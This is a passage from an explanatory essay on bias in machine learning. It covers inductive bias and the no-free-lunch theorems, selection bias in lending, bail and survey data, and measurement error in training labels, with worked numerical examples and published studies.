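The mistakes in each column add up to four, as they would for a learner that predicted one of each. Across all the possibilities, then, a sensible extrapolation from six bad bowls does no better than its opposite.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that if every possible situation gets equal weight, any two learning algorithms make the same average number of errors on cases outside their training data. This is one of the results now called the no-free-lunch theorems. It applies even to cross-validation, the standard practice of testing candidate methods on data held back from training and choosing the one that does best. On this average, cross-validation has no advantage over "anti-cross-validation",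 which chooses the one that does worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion that all algorithms are equally justified. They point out that giving every possibility equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because however many bowls someone has tried, the next new kind is still a coin toss. Wolpert defended the equal weights by arguing that nobody can prove the world is more orderly than that, so people who trust a particular algorithm must justify their trust. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the equal weights are also an assumption, which Wolpert must justify. This seems right, and Wolpert himself denied that algorithms perform equally well in practice.

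A weaker claim, close to Mitchell's, still holds. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it fails and another algorithm succeeds. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that many standard algorithms also take a model as input, meaning a set of candidate rules that the user thinks plausible for the problem. If the set is not too complex and the examples are drawn independently from the cases of interest, theory guarantees that the candidate with the fewest training errors will, given enough data, probably perform almost as well as the best rule in the set. There is no such guarantee for the candidate with the most errors. So there are good reasons to prefer one method to another, relative to a choice of model, and the inductive bias is explicit enough for people to debate.

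Sterkenburg (2026), in *Values in Machine Learning*, gives the example of the program that LeCun and his colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They designed its network around the fact that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in the others. Building in this assumption gave the program an inductive bias, which made it more accurate. The training digits came from zip codes on mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and the program made some of its mistakes on writing styles that the training set lacked. Those mistakes came from the sample, and removing the assumption about images would not have fixed them.

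### From inductive bias to unfairness

Some philosophers draw a moral conclusion from these results. Dotan (2018), in *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that choosing between hypotheses always involves non-epistemic values (aims other than finding the truth, such as moral or political ones). Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, reaches a similar view from the fact that evidence never singles out one conclusion. Sterkenburg thinks neither argument establishes its conclusion. Data alone can't settle what to predict, but the further assumption needed may be a belief about how images work, held because it seems true. He agrees that considerations other than truth play a part when people build real systems. LeCun's team, for instance, chose an error measure that made training tractable, though the evidence didn't require it.

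Even if Dotan and Johnson are right that "all learning is biased", this does not show that any particular model is unfair. The claim is equally true of a scrupulous lender's model and of one that rejects everyone in group B, so it gives no reason to object only to the second. A critic has to name a specific assumption and explain what is wrong with it. Johnson does this with an example that Sterkenburg retells. Regulators approved a sleeping drug after trials that ignored differences between male and female metabolism, and women took doses that were too high. Treating everyone's metabolism as alike was a simplifying assumption, and so an inductive bias. It was objectionable because it was false and harmed women. Nobody could have recommended a dose without some assumption about how the people in a trial resemble everyone else.

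## Selection bias in the data

Lenders find out who repays only among the applicants they chose to lend to. Economists and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A lender could estimate the repayment rate of all its applicants without bias if it lent to a random sample of them. Courts have the same problem, since a judge learns whether a defendant would misbehave on bail only by releasing him. Labour economists have it too because, as Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019) point out in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, they can observe market wages only for people with jobs.

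A causal graph can represent selection bias with one extra variable, S, which equals 1 for cases that enter the data and 0 for the rest. Arrows into S show what affects entry. Analysts see only the cases with S = 1 and want to know how much they can infer from them about the whole population.

### What the selected cases can reveal

In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) proved when selected data are enough to recover P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y, such as repayment, among people with known traits X, such as income. Let S indicate whether a person entered the data. With no data except the selected cases and no assumptions except those in the causal graph, P(Y | X) is recoverable if and only if Y is independent of S given X. This means that, among people with the same X, knowing whether someone entered the data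 gives no further clue to the outcome.

If selected and unselected people with the same traits have the same outcomes, an analyst can get the answer from the selected ones. Without that condition, the data may not be enough. The proof, for a simple graph, constructs two worlds that have different answers but produce identical data. Suppose half of all applicants would repay, and the lender lends to 60% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters. Three quarters of its borrowers then repay. In another world, three quarters of all applicants would repay and the lender picks its borrowers by lottery, so three quarters of the borrowers repay there too. A lender that has only its loan records can't tell which world it is in, however many loans it makes, unless it assumes more than the graph does. James Heckman's 1979 correction, for instance, assumes that relationships are linear and errors follow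 a normal distribution.

Suppose the invented lender, with its 1,000 applicants in each group, approves 90% of high-income applicants and 30% of low-income ones, regardless of group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-income borrowers | 600 | 300 |
| High-income borrowers who repay | 540 | 270 |
| Low-income borrowers | 100 | 200 |
| Low-income borrowers who repay | 60 | 120 |
| Repayment rate among borrowers | 85.7% | 78% |
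| Repayment rate among all applicants | 80% | 70% |

Both groups look safer than they are, because the lender turned away most of the low-income applicants, who default more often. But the repayment rates at each income level are correct. In each group, 90% of high-income borrowers and 60% of low-income borrowers repaid, just as all applicants with those incomes would have. The lender considered only income, so the independence condition holds when X is income. It fails when X is only the group, because borrowers in each group have higher incomes, on average, than the applicants the lender rejected. The loan book is therefore biased for estimating repayment rates by group but unbiased for estimating them by income, and a model that predicts repayment from income could learn the correct rates from it.

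*The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about loan records in general. If an algorithm made the past decisions using only recorded features, and those features account for any difference in repayment between groups, analysts can learn how the features relate to repayment. But they can't learn how common the features are among applicants, because the decisions changed how common they are in the records.

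Outside data can fill the gap. If the lender kept the application forms of people it rejected, it can work out its approval rates and weight each borrower by the inverse of the relevant one. A high-income borrower then counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11 applicants, and a low-income borrower as 1/0.3, or about 3.33. The weighted number of repayers per 1,000 applicants is:

- Group A: 540/0.9 + 60/0.3 = 600 + 200 = 800
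- Group B: 270/0.9 + 120/0.3 = 300 + 400 = 700

This method, called inverse-probability weighting, restores the true rates of 80% and 70%. Bareinboim and colleagues give a formula that reaches the same answer by another route. Let C be a trait, here income, that someone has measured among the selected cases and, together with X, in the whole population. If Y is independent of S given X and C, then

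P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, c, S = 1) × P(c | X)

where the sum runs over the possible values c of C. The loan book supplies the first factor and the application forms supply the second. For group B, this gives (90% × 1/3) + (60% × 2/3) = 70%.

Neither method would work if the lender had rejected every low-income applicant, because there would be no low-income repayments to weight. If it had approved one in a hundred of them, each of those borrowers would stand for a hundred applicants, and a few defaults would change the estimate greatly. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (Hafer and Marx, 2025) adapts the approach to outcomes measured on a continuous scale. Its method fits one regression to the selected cases, uses it to predict outcomes in an outside dataset free of selection, and fits a second regression to the predictions. This method also depends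 on having the right outside data. In the paper's loan example, these include people's spending, which helps explain who got a loan.

### When officers act on unrecorded impressions

Suppose instead that loan officers meet each applicant and decide partly on an impression they don't record. In group A, they approve 720 of the 800 people who would repay and 100 of the 200 who would default. In group B, they approve 350 of the 700 who would repay and 60 of the 300 who would default. Among approved applicants, the repayment rate is 87.8% (720/820) in A and 85.4% (350/410) in B. The difference between the groups shrinks from ten percentage points among all applicants to 2.4 among those approved, even though the officers turned away half of the people in B who would have repaid.

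Weighting by income barely changes this. If the officers' impressions reflect who will repay but are otherwise unrelated to income, the weighted rates are 87.1% for A and 84.5% for B. The officers separated good risks from bad ones by their impressions, not by income, so adjusting for income leaves most of the distortion in place. Goel and colleagues prove that when unrecorded features directly affect both the decision and repayment, the relation between recorded features and repayment cannot be recovered. A model trained on these loans would estimate that about 79% of low-income applicants in group B repay, when the true figure is 60%.

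One quantity, the odds ratio, is still correct in group B's loan book. Among all applicants, the odds of repayment are 9 to 1 for people with high incomes and 1.5 to 1 for people with low incomes, a ratio of six. In the loan book, the odds are 22.5 to 1 and 3.75 to 1, both far too high, but their ratio is still six. Bareinboim and colleagues note that the odds ratio can be recovered when only the outcome affects who enters the data, which is why medical researchers can learn from case-control studies that deliberately recruit people who are already ill. It could not be recovered here if the officers had also taken income into account in an unknown way.

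The loan book also sets limits on the true repayment rates. In group A, 720 people repaid, and the lender doesn't know whether the 180 it rejected would have. If none of them would have repaid, the true rate is 720/1,000, or 72%. If all of them would have, it is 900/1,000, or 90%. In group B, 350 people repaid and the lender rejected 590, so the rate is between 35% and 94%. These worst-case bounds, associated with the economist Charles Manski, require no assumptions about how the officers chose, and the gap between them equals the share of applicants the lender rejected.

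A lender can't tell from bounds this wide which group is the better risk, since A's repayment rate could be 55 points above B's or 22 points below it. The lender can narrow the bounds by assuming more. If it assumes the people it rejected were no more likely to repay than the people it approved, the upper bounds fall to 87.8% and 85.4%. That assumption seems plausible for loan officers trying to avoid defaults, but it would be false if they were turning away good risks out of prejudice.

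Selection also undermines fairness tests that use the same records. Goel and colleagues took data on COMPAS defendants, with cases missing from the training data, and applied a method for equalising two groups' false positive rates. The gap between the groups was about 0.2 percentage points in the training data and 6.1 points in the test data, so a developer who checked only the training data would have thought the problem was solved.

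### Why more records do not help

Some people expect a large enough dataset to overcome selection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why it usually doesn't. Let f be the share of the population that enters the data, σ the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ the correlation, across the whole population, between the outcome and entering the data. Then

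sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

This is an identity, which holds for any sample as long as the recorded outcomes are accurate. To derive it, write E for an average over the whole population. The sample average is E[SY]/E[S], so subtracting the population average leaves

(E[SY] − E[S] × E[Y]) / E[S]

The numerator is the covariance of S and Y, which equals ρ times the product of their standard deviations. Since S is always 0 or 1, its average is f and its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this standard deviation by the average gives the middle term of the identity.

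For group B under the impressionable officers, the share of applicants approved (f) is 0.41, the standard deviation of repayment (σ) is about 0.458, and the correlation between approval and repayment (ρ) is about 0.28. Since √((1 − f)/f) is about 1.20, the identity gives an error of 0.28 × 1.20 × 0.458, or about 0.154. The loan book therefore overstates the group's repayment rate by 15.4 percentage points.

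The number of records enters the formula only through f, the fraction of the population they cover. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ extremely close to zero, typically around one divided by the square root of the population size. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, nothing keeps it there. Meng estimates from a large survey about the 2016 US election that the correlation between voting for Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. To see how much damage this does, set the squared error from the identity equal to σ²/n, the expected squared error of a small random sample of size n. That gives

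n = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of all eligible voters, are about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample. Even answers from half the electorate, about 115 million people, would be only as accurate as 40,000 from a random sample. The error disappears when every eligible voter answers, but a survey has to come very close to a full census before its size makes up for even slight selection bias.

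The pandemic provided an unusually clear test, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted vaccinations independently of the surveys that asked about them. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three online surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose:

| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate in May 2021 |
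|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

According to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021), the Delphi–Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%. Its margin of error was too small to see on a graph. Meng's identity implies that a correlation of only about 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering the survey was enough to produce that error in a population of roughly 255 million American adults. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. Their calculation depends on the CDC's count, but even if that count was off by 5%, the survey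 still overestimated uptake in May by between 14 and 20 percentage points.

Weighting did not remove the bias from the large surveys. Delphi–Facebook weighted its answers by age and gender but not by education, and after weighting, people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its sample, compared with 39% of adults. The Census Bureau did weight by education and race, yet its estimate was still more than ten points too high. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and living in a rural area also played a part, but neither survey asked about partisanship or weighted by location within states. If partisanship did play a part, the Census Bureau had no record of a factor that biased its data, like a lender whose officers act on unrecorded impressions.

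The Axios–Ipsos survey did better mainly because of how it recruited people. Ipsos contacts a random sample of postal addresses and gives tablets and internet access to people who have neither. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its waves using only age and gender, as Delphi–Facebook had, and the result overestimated vaccination by 2 points. Delphi–Facebook's own estimate at the time was 11 points too high. Small surveys are not always accurate, though, and two of three other small or medium-sized surveys they examined also missed the CDC's figure.

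A reply called *Big data, big problems* (2021) accepts that Delphi–Facebook overestimated vaccination but argues that no single number can measure a survey's fitness for every purpose, and that this survey was still useful for following trends. Meng also holds that data quality depends on a study's purpose, but the evidence here counts against the claim about trends. The overestimates grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey made vaccination seem to rise faster than it did. The defence works better for comparisons between states. In March, the survey's ranking of states by vaccination had a correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's, where 1 means the same order. By May it was 0.78, which might be good enough for deciding where to send a vaccination campaign, even though the survey's national figure was further off than ever.

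### Designs that add information

If more of the same records can't help, researchers need records that arise in a different way. Suppose the lender assigns applicants to officers at random, and one officer is very lenient. Of 1,000 applicants from group B, she approves 690 of the 700 who would repay and 260 of the 300 who would default. The worst-case bounds on her applicants' repayment rate run from 69% to 74%, because the outcome is unknown for only the 50 people she rejected. Random assignment makes her applicants similar to other officers' applicants, so the bounds apply approximately to all of group B, including those who saw stricter officers.

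The lender can use that figure to assess the other officers. If 70% of group B would repay, officers who approved 350 repayers out of 1,000 B applicants approved half of the group's 700 repayers. The same calculation shows that they approved 90% of group A's repayers. The lender could then see that these officers treated equally good risks differently, even though it never learned whether any particular rejected applicant would have repaid.

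Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) use this reasoning in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. New York City assigns bail judges to defendants almost at random, and some judges release many more people than others. If a judge released everyone, that judge's cases would show how many defendants of each race fail to appear in court or are arrested again. No judge does this, so the researchers extrapolate from the most lenient judges. They find that judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants, and that 4.2 points of this gap remain when comparing defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. The result depends on the extrapolation, but it changed little when the researchers tried other methods of extrapolating.

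*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024) applies the same method to training data. A conventional algorithm, trained only on released defendants, gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Arnold and colleagues used the judges' differing release rates to estimate what the missing outcomes would have been on average, and how they related to race and to inputs such as prior convictions. They then adjusted the inputs to remove racial differences between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The new algorithm eliminated the gap in scores and had a mean squared error 12.1% lower than the conventional one. They caution that the adjustment may conflict with US law on disparate treatment because it uses race explicitly.

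Police records are harder to repair, because people whom the police never stopped usually leave no record at all. Suppose officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people doing something suspicious, and in each group 100 cases are serious and 900 are minor. They stop everyone in the serious cases and use force on 20% of them. In the minor cases, they stop 400 Black people and 100 white people, and use force on 4% of the Black people and 2% of the white people they stop. In total, they use force on 36 of the Black people they saw, or 3.6%, and 22 of the white people, or 2.2%. But the records cover only the stops, and there the rates are 36 in 500 for Black people, or 7.2%, and 22 in 200 for white people, or 11%. An analyst who has only these records might conclude that the police are gentler with Black people. The many minor stops of Black people lower their recorded rate, and the analyst could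 detect this only with data on people whom the officers saw and did not stop.

Selection can also create misleading patterns in training data. Zhu, Sabri and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* with an imaginary table of nine people, six of whom are in police records. In the full table, three of the five young people and two of the four older people are high risk, so age hardly matters. But in the police records, all three young people are high risk and only one of the three older people is. A model trained on those records would learn to treat youth as a sign of high risk. Their method uses knowledge of how the police collected the data, plus any available outside statistics, to calculate the range in which a fairness measure must lie for the whole population. They also find that selection does not always make a model unfair,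 so a critic has to show how it does so in a given case.

Even wide bounds can be enough to choose between two algorithms. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether a bank or court could replace its current algorithm with one that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. They fill in every missing outcome with the current algorithm's prediction, which favours that algorithm as much as possible because it counts all of those predictions as correct. If another algorithm is still more accurate for both groups, it is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes were.

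For example, suppose a lender compares an algorithm with a rival, and the two disagree about 60 past borrowers and 20 rejected applicants in a group. The rival is right about 45 of the borrowers and wrong about 15, so it makes 30 fewer mistakes on borrowers. Even if it is wrong about all 20 rejected applicants, it still makes ten fewer mistakes overall. The lender can therefore know that the rival is better for that group without knowing how many mistakes either algorithm makes.

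Liu and colleagues prove that when their test shows room for improvement, a single alternative algorithm would improve on the current one whatever the missing outcomes are. Their result covers yes-or-no outcomes and measures fairness by the share of each group that gets a favourable decision, which can be calculated without knowing who would have repaid. The result matters for US employment law, under which a hiring test that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. If Liu and colleagues' test finds no such alternative, the current algorithm may still be a poor one, because the data may be too incomplete to show it.

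### Applicants, or everyone who might have applied?

All these methods require choosing a target population first. The invented lender's true rate for group B is 70% because 700 of the group's 1,000 applicants would repay. But suppose another 1,000 people in group B wanted a loan and never applied, perhaps because they expected a refusal, and 600 of them would have repaid. The rate for everyone in the group who wanted a loan is then 1,300/2,000, or 65%. The weighted estimate of 70% is unbiased for applicants but five percentage points too high for everyone who wanted a loan.

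A statistical test can compare a sample with a population only after someone has chosen the population. A lender setting interest rates for its applicants has good reason to focus on applicants. A regulator who wants to know whether the lender serves its city fairly may care more about people who didn't apply, since a reputation for rejecting group B could keep most of the group from applying even if the lender treats every applicant fairly.

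Arnold and colleagues also had to choose a population, and in New York they chose defendants who come before a bail judge. They state that they hold fixed any discrimination in policing or housing that helped bring those defendants there. This isolates the judges' part in the disparity, which a court can address. A study of how the whole justice system treats Black New Yorkers would need to start with the city's residents and include data on people the police never arrested. Developers who train a language model on web text must similarly decide whether it should represent the people who write online or everyone who speaks the language.

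## Measurement error in the labels

A lender's records can include the right people but misreport whether they repaid. The officers who acted on impressions approved 410 applicants from group B, and 350 of them, or 85.4%, repaid. Suppose one in ten of those who repaid made the final payment by cheque, and the lender's software failed to register those payments. The records would then show only 315 repayments, or 76.8%, and a model trained on them would overestimate these borrowers' risk.

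Anyone with the bank statements could find this mistake. Many labels are harder to check because they stand for things nobody can observe directly.

### Constructs, proxies and measurement models

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) bring to machine learning a framework that social scientists use to measure constructs, which are attributes that can't be observed directly, such as health need, creditworthiness and teacher effectiveness. A proxy is a recorded variable used in place of a construct, as a lender might use past repayment in place of creditworthiness. A measurement model is a statistical model of how the construct gives rise to the proxy.

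Jacobs and Wallach start with height, which is easy to measure. If h is a person's true height, each reading equals h plus an error. When the errors average zero, the average of the readings gets closer to h as more are taken. The errors in heights reported on dating websites don't average zero. They cite a study in which both men and women overstated their height, and men did so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would not remove this error, and the height difference between men and women would look larger than it is.

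Measuring a construct also requires an assumption about how it relates to the data collected. For example, the UK's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages they received in a one-month window. Human Rights Watch reported that someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefits. Both payments were recorded correctly, but the calculation relied on the false assumption that each window would contain one month's pay.

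A measure is reliable if repeating it gives similar results. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a model that rated teachers by changes in their students' test scores. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the scores were probably unreliable. A measure is valid if it captures the construct it stands for. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity, of which five are especially useful for checking training labels:

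| Kind of validity | Question about the label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does it cover everything that belongs to the construct, and nothing else? | Arrests leave out crimes that never led to an arrest, and include false arrests. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same construct? | Crime scores that all rely on arrests may agree because they share the same flaw. |
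| Discriminant | Does it also pick up some other construct? | Medical spending reflects access to care as well as illness. |
| Predictive | Does it predict other things that the construct should predict? | Patients with equal predicted needs should be about equally healthy. |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Rating teachers by test scores encourages them to teach to the test. |

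A label can be reliable without being valid. Adding up the same medical bills always gives the same total, but the total may be a poor guide to how ill the patient is.

### Errors that differ between groups

The same officers approved 820 applicants from group A, of whom 720 repaid. The table shows what the lender's records would contain if the software missed one repayment in ten in both groups, or in only one of them:

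| Where the software misses repayments | Recorded rate, group A | Recorded rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 87.8% | 85.4% |
| Both groups | 79.0% | 76.8% |
| Group B only | 87.8% | 76.8% |
| Group A only | 79.0% | 85.4% |

When the error rate is the same in both groups, both look worse than they are, but they stay in the right order and the gap between them shrinks slightly. Differential error is more dangerous because it affects one group more than another, even among people with the same true outcome. In this example, it can widen the gap from 2.4 points to 11, or make group B look safer than group A.

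In hospitals, differential error can arise when someone records missing information as a "no". *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies data in which untested patients count as healthy. Suppose 10% of men and 10% of women have a heart condition, and doctors test 80% of the men who have it but only 50% of the women who do. Even if the test is never wrong, the records will show the condition in 8% of men and 5% of women. A model trained on these records might recommend fewer women for testing, which would perpetuate the error.

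Their method starts with a model trained only on the tested patients. It uses this model to estimate how likely each untested patient is to be ill, then retrains on everyone, accounting for each patient's chance of being tested. In simulations and on hospital sepsis data, the method narrowed differences in performance between groups without making the predictions worse overall. It assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, group membership affects who gets tested but not who is ill.

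### Cost in place of need

For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had unusually full access to a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such algorithms to roughly 200 million people a year.

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the program automatically, and doctors considered whether to enroll others above the 55th.

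The researchers then compared the scores with how ill the patients were. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

However, the algorithm treated the two groups almost alike when predicting cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including the difficulty of getting to appointments, distrust of the health system, and discrimination. Whatever the reasons, even a perfect prediction of cost would have understated Black patients' needs. The spending records had a large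 differential error when used to measure need, though not when used to measure spending.

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms on two thirds of the data, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the top 3% of patients in the remaining third:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
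|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. But the selected patients accounted for less of the spending, so a hospital that mainly wants to control costs has some reason to keep total cost as the label.

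The paper also gives a larger figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation, not from changing the label. The simulation repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. These swaps relied on knowing how ill the patients turned out to be, which an algorithm has to predict.

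Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores. Changing the label corrected much more of it. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

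A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for health. People who see doctors less often may get fewer diagnoses, so even the new label could understate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is "no single, precise way" to measure health. But blood tests and blood-pressure readings showed the same pattern as the count, so the result is unlikely to come from how they measured illness.

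### Recovering the true rate

An analyst who cannot replace a bad label can sometimes correct for its errors. For a yes-or-no label such as repayment, two numbers describe the errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of true repayers recorded as repayers, and *specificity* is the share of true defaulters recorded as defaulters.

Let p be the true repayment rate. Correctly recorded repayers make up sensitivity × p of all borrowers, and defaulters wrongly recorded as repayers make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). Adding the two gives

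observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In group B the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 100%, so the true rate is 76.8%/0.9, or 85.4%. If the software also recorded one default in five as a repayment, 12 of the 60 defaulters would join the 315 recorded repayers and the observed rate would be 79.8%. The formula would again give 85.4%, from (79.8% − 20%)/0.7.

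The formula does not work when sensitivity and specificity add up to one. Repayers and defaulters are then equally likely to be recorded as having repaid, so the label contains no information about who repaid.

Even when it works, the formula corrects the rate, not the individual records. The lender can work out that 35 of its 95 recorded defaulters really repaid, but not which 35. It still knows nothing about the applicants its officers rejected. To correct a model that predicts repayment from income, the lender would need the error rates at each income level, since people with low incomes might pay by cheque more often.

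The same approach works for labels with more than two categories. The error rates then form a matrix, which the analyst inverts instead of dividing. Judea Pearl's *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (2012) uses this method to recover the effect of a treatment when the analyst has only a noisy record of something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounding with Large Language Model Classification* (2024), the noisy record is a language model's judgement of whether each patient smokes.

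### Where the error rates come from

The lender needs information beyond the 410 loan records to determine their sensitivity. Even if the lender knows that no default is recorded as a repayment, both the sensitivity and the true repayment rate could be anywhere from 76.8% to 100%.

The lender could check a random subsample. Suppose it examines bank statements for 82 of the 410 borrowers and finds that 70 repaid, of whom its records show 63. That suggests a sensitivity of 90%. But with only 70 repayers, the sensitivity could plausibly be from about 83% to 97%, which puts the corrected repayment rate between about 79% and 93%. If the error may differ between groups, the lender has to check enough people in each.

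Such checks exist for diabetes, because a blood test can reveal the disease in people who have never been diagnosed. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) cites an estimate that 29% of Americans with diabetes who lack health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those who have it. The sensitivity of a diagnosis is therefore 71% for uninsured people and 84% for insured people. If 14% of each group had diabetes, 9.9% of uninsured people and 11.8% of insured people would have a diagnosis, so the group with less access to doctors would look healthier.

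A model trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes, and adding insurance status as an input made its predictions worse. Mikhaeil and colleagues built a model in which uninsured people must be more severely ill than insured people before they are diagnosed, and used outside estimates to set the size of that difference. Its predictions were about as good as those of a model trained on blood tests.

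Several independent records can sometimes take the place of a check. Suppose a credit bureau also tracks the 410 borrowers, and neither the bureau nor the lender ever records a default as a repayment. The bureau shows 280 repayments, so all 280 of those borrowers really repaid. The lender's records show 252 of them as repaid, or 90%. If the bureau and the lender make their mistakes independently, the lender should also have recorded 90% of all repayments. It recorded 315, so the true total is 315/0.9, or 350.

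This calculation depends heavily on the bureau's data being independent of the lender's. If the bureau copied the lender's data, every repayment it showed would also appear in the lender's records, and the calculation would wrongly give a sensitivity of 100%. Agreement between crime scores that all rely on arrests is misleading in the same way.

The calculation also needs more data if both records can contain false repayments. It then has five unknowns (the true rate and each record's sensitivity and specificity), but two yes-or-no records supply only three independent proportions. A third independent record brings the totals to seven unknowns and seven proportions, which is generally enough to estimate the unknowns if each record does better than chance.

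*Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference* (Kuroki and Pearl, 2014) derived conditions of this kind for estimating a treatment's effect when nobody directly recorded a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025) explains that one proxy for that cause is enough if its error rates are known and it does not influence the treatment or outcome. If the error rates are unknown, a second proxy can sometimes make them identifiable, as long as both proxies are informative enough. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) extends the result to proxies that influence the outcome. For instance, a credit rating measures borrowers' reliability but also affects the interest they pay, and so perhaps whether they repay. In such cases, the error rates are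 no longer identifiable, but the treatment's effect still can be.

### When only an assumption is left

Crime has no equivalent of the blood test. Surveys ask people about offences they have committed, but nobody can check the answers against a true count. Mikhaeil and colleagues use a simplified model to show what arrest records leave open. In it, all quantities are relative to the average, and leaving out random variation,

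behaviour = β × policing

arrests = α × policing + γ × behaviour

Here β describes how criminal behaviour differs between heavily and lightly policed neighbourhoods, γ describes how strongly behaviour affects arrests, and α describes how many extra arrests policing produces for the same behaviour. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

arrests = (α + βγ) × policing

An analyst can learn the sum α + βγ from arrest records, but not β or γ. Suppose the sum is 0.2 and γ is 0.4. If people behave the same everywhere but police arrest more of them in some neighbourhoods, β is 0 and α is 0.2. If police treat the same behaviour alike everywhere but behaviour differs, β is 0.5 and α is 0. Both cases produce the same arrest records, so collecting more years of them would not show which is true.

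In simulations with roughly correct values for β and γ, the researchers' model predicted behaviour almost as well as one trained on behaviour itself. With the wrong β, its errors depended on the neighbourhood. An analyst who trains an ordinary model on arrests avoids choosing a value for β, but the model's accuracy depends on the true value all the same. Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis when the values are unknown, which here means repeating the predictions for a range of values of β and γ and seeing how much they change. (The name has nothing to do with the sensitivity of a label.)

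### When people disagree about the right answer

Whether someone committed a crime is a matter of fact, even if nobody can find it out. Some other labels describe constructs that Jacobs and Wallach call "essentially contested", meaning that people understand them in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Plausible examples are toxicity in online comments, the quality of a text, and being a good employee. Checking a subsample of these labels requires someone to know the right answers, and people disagree about what makes an answer right.

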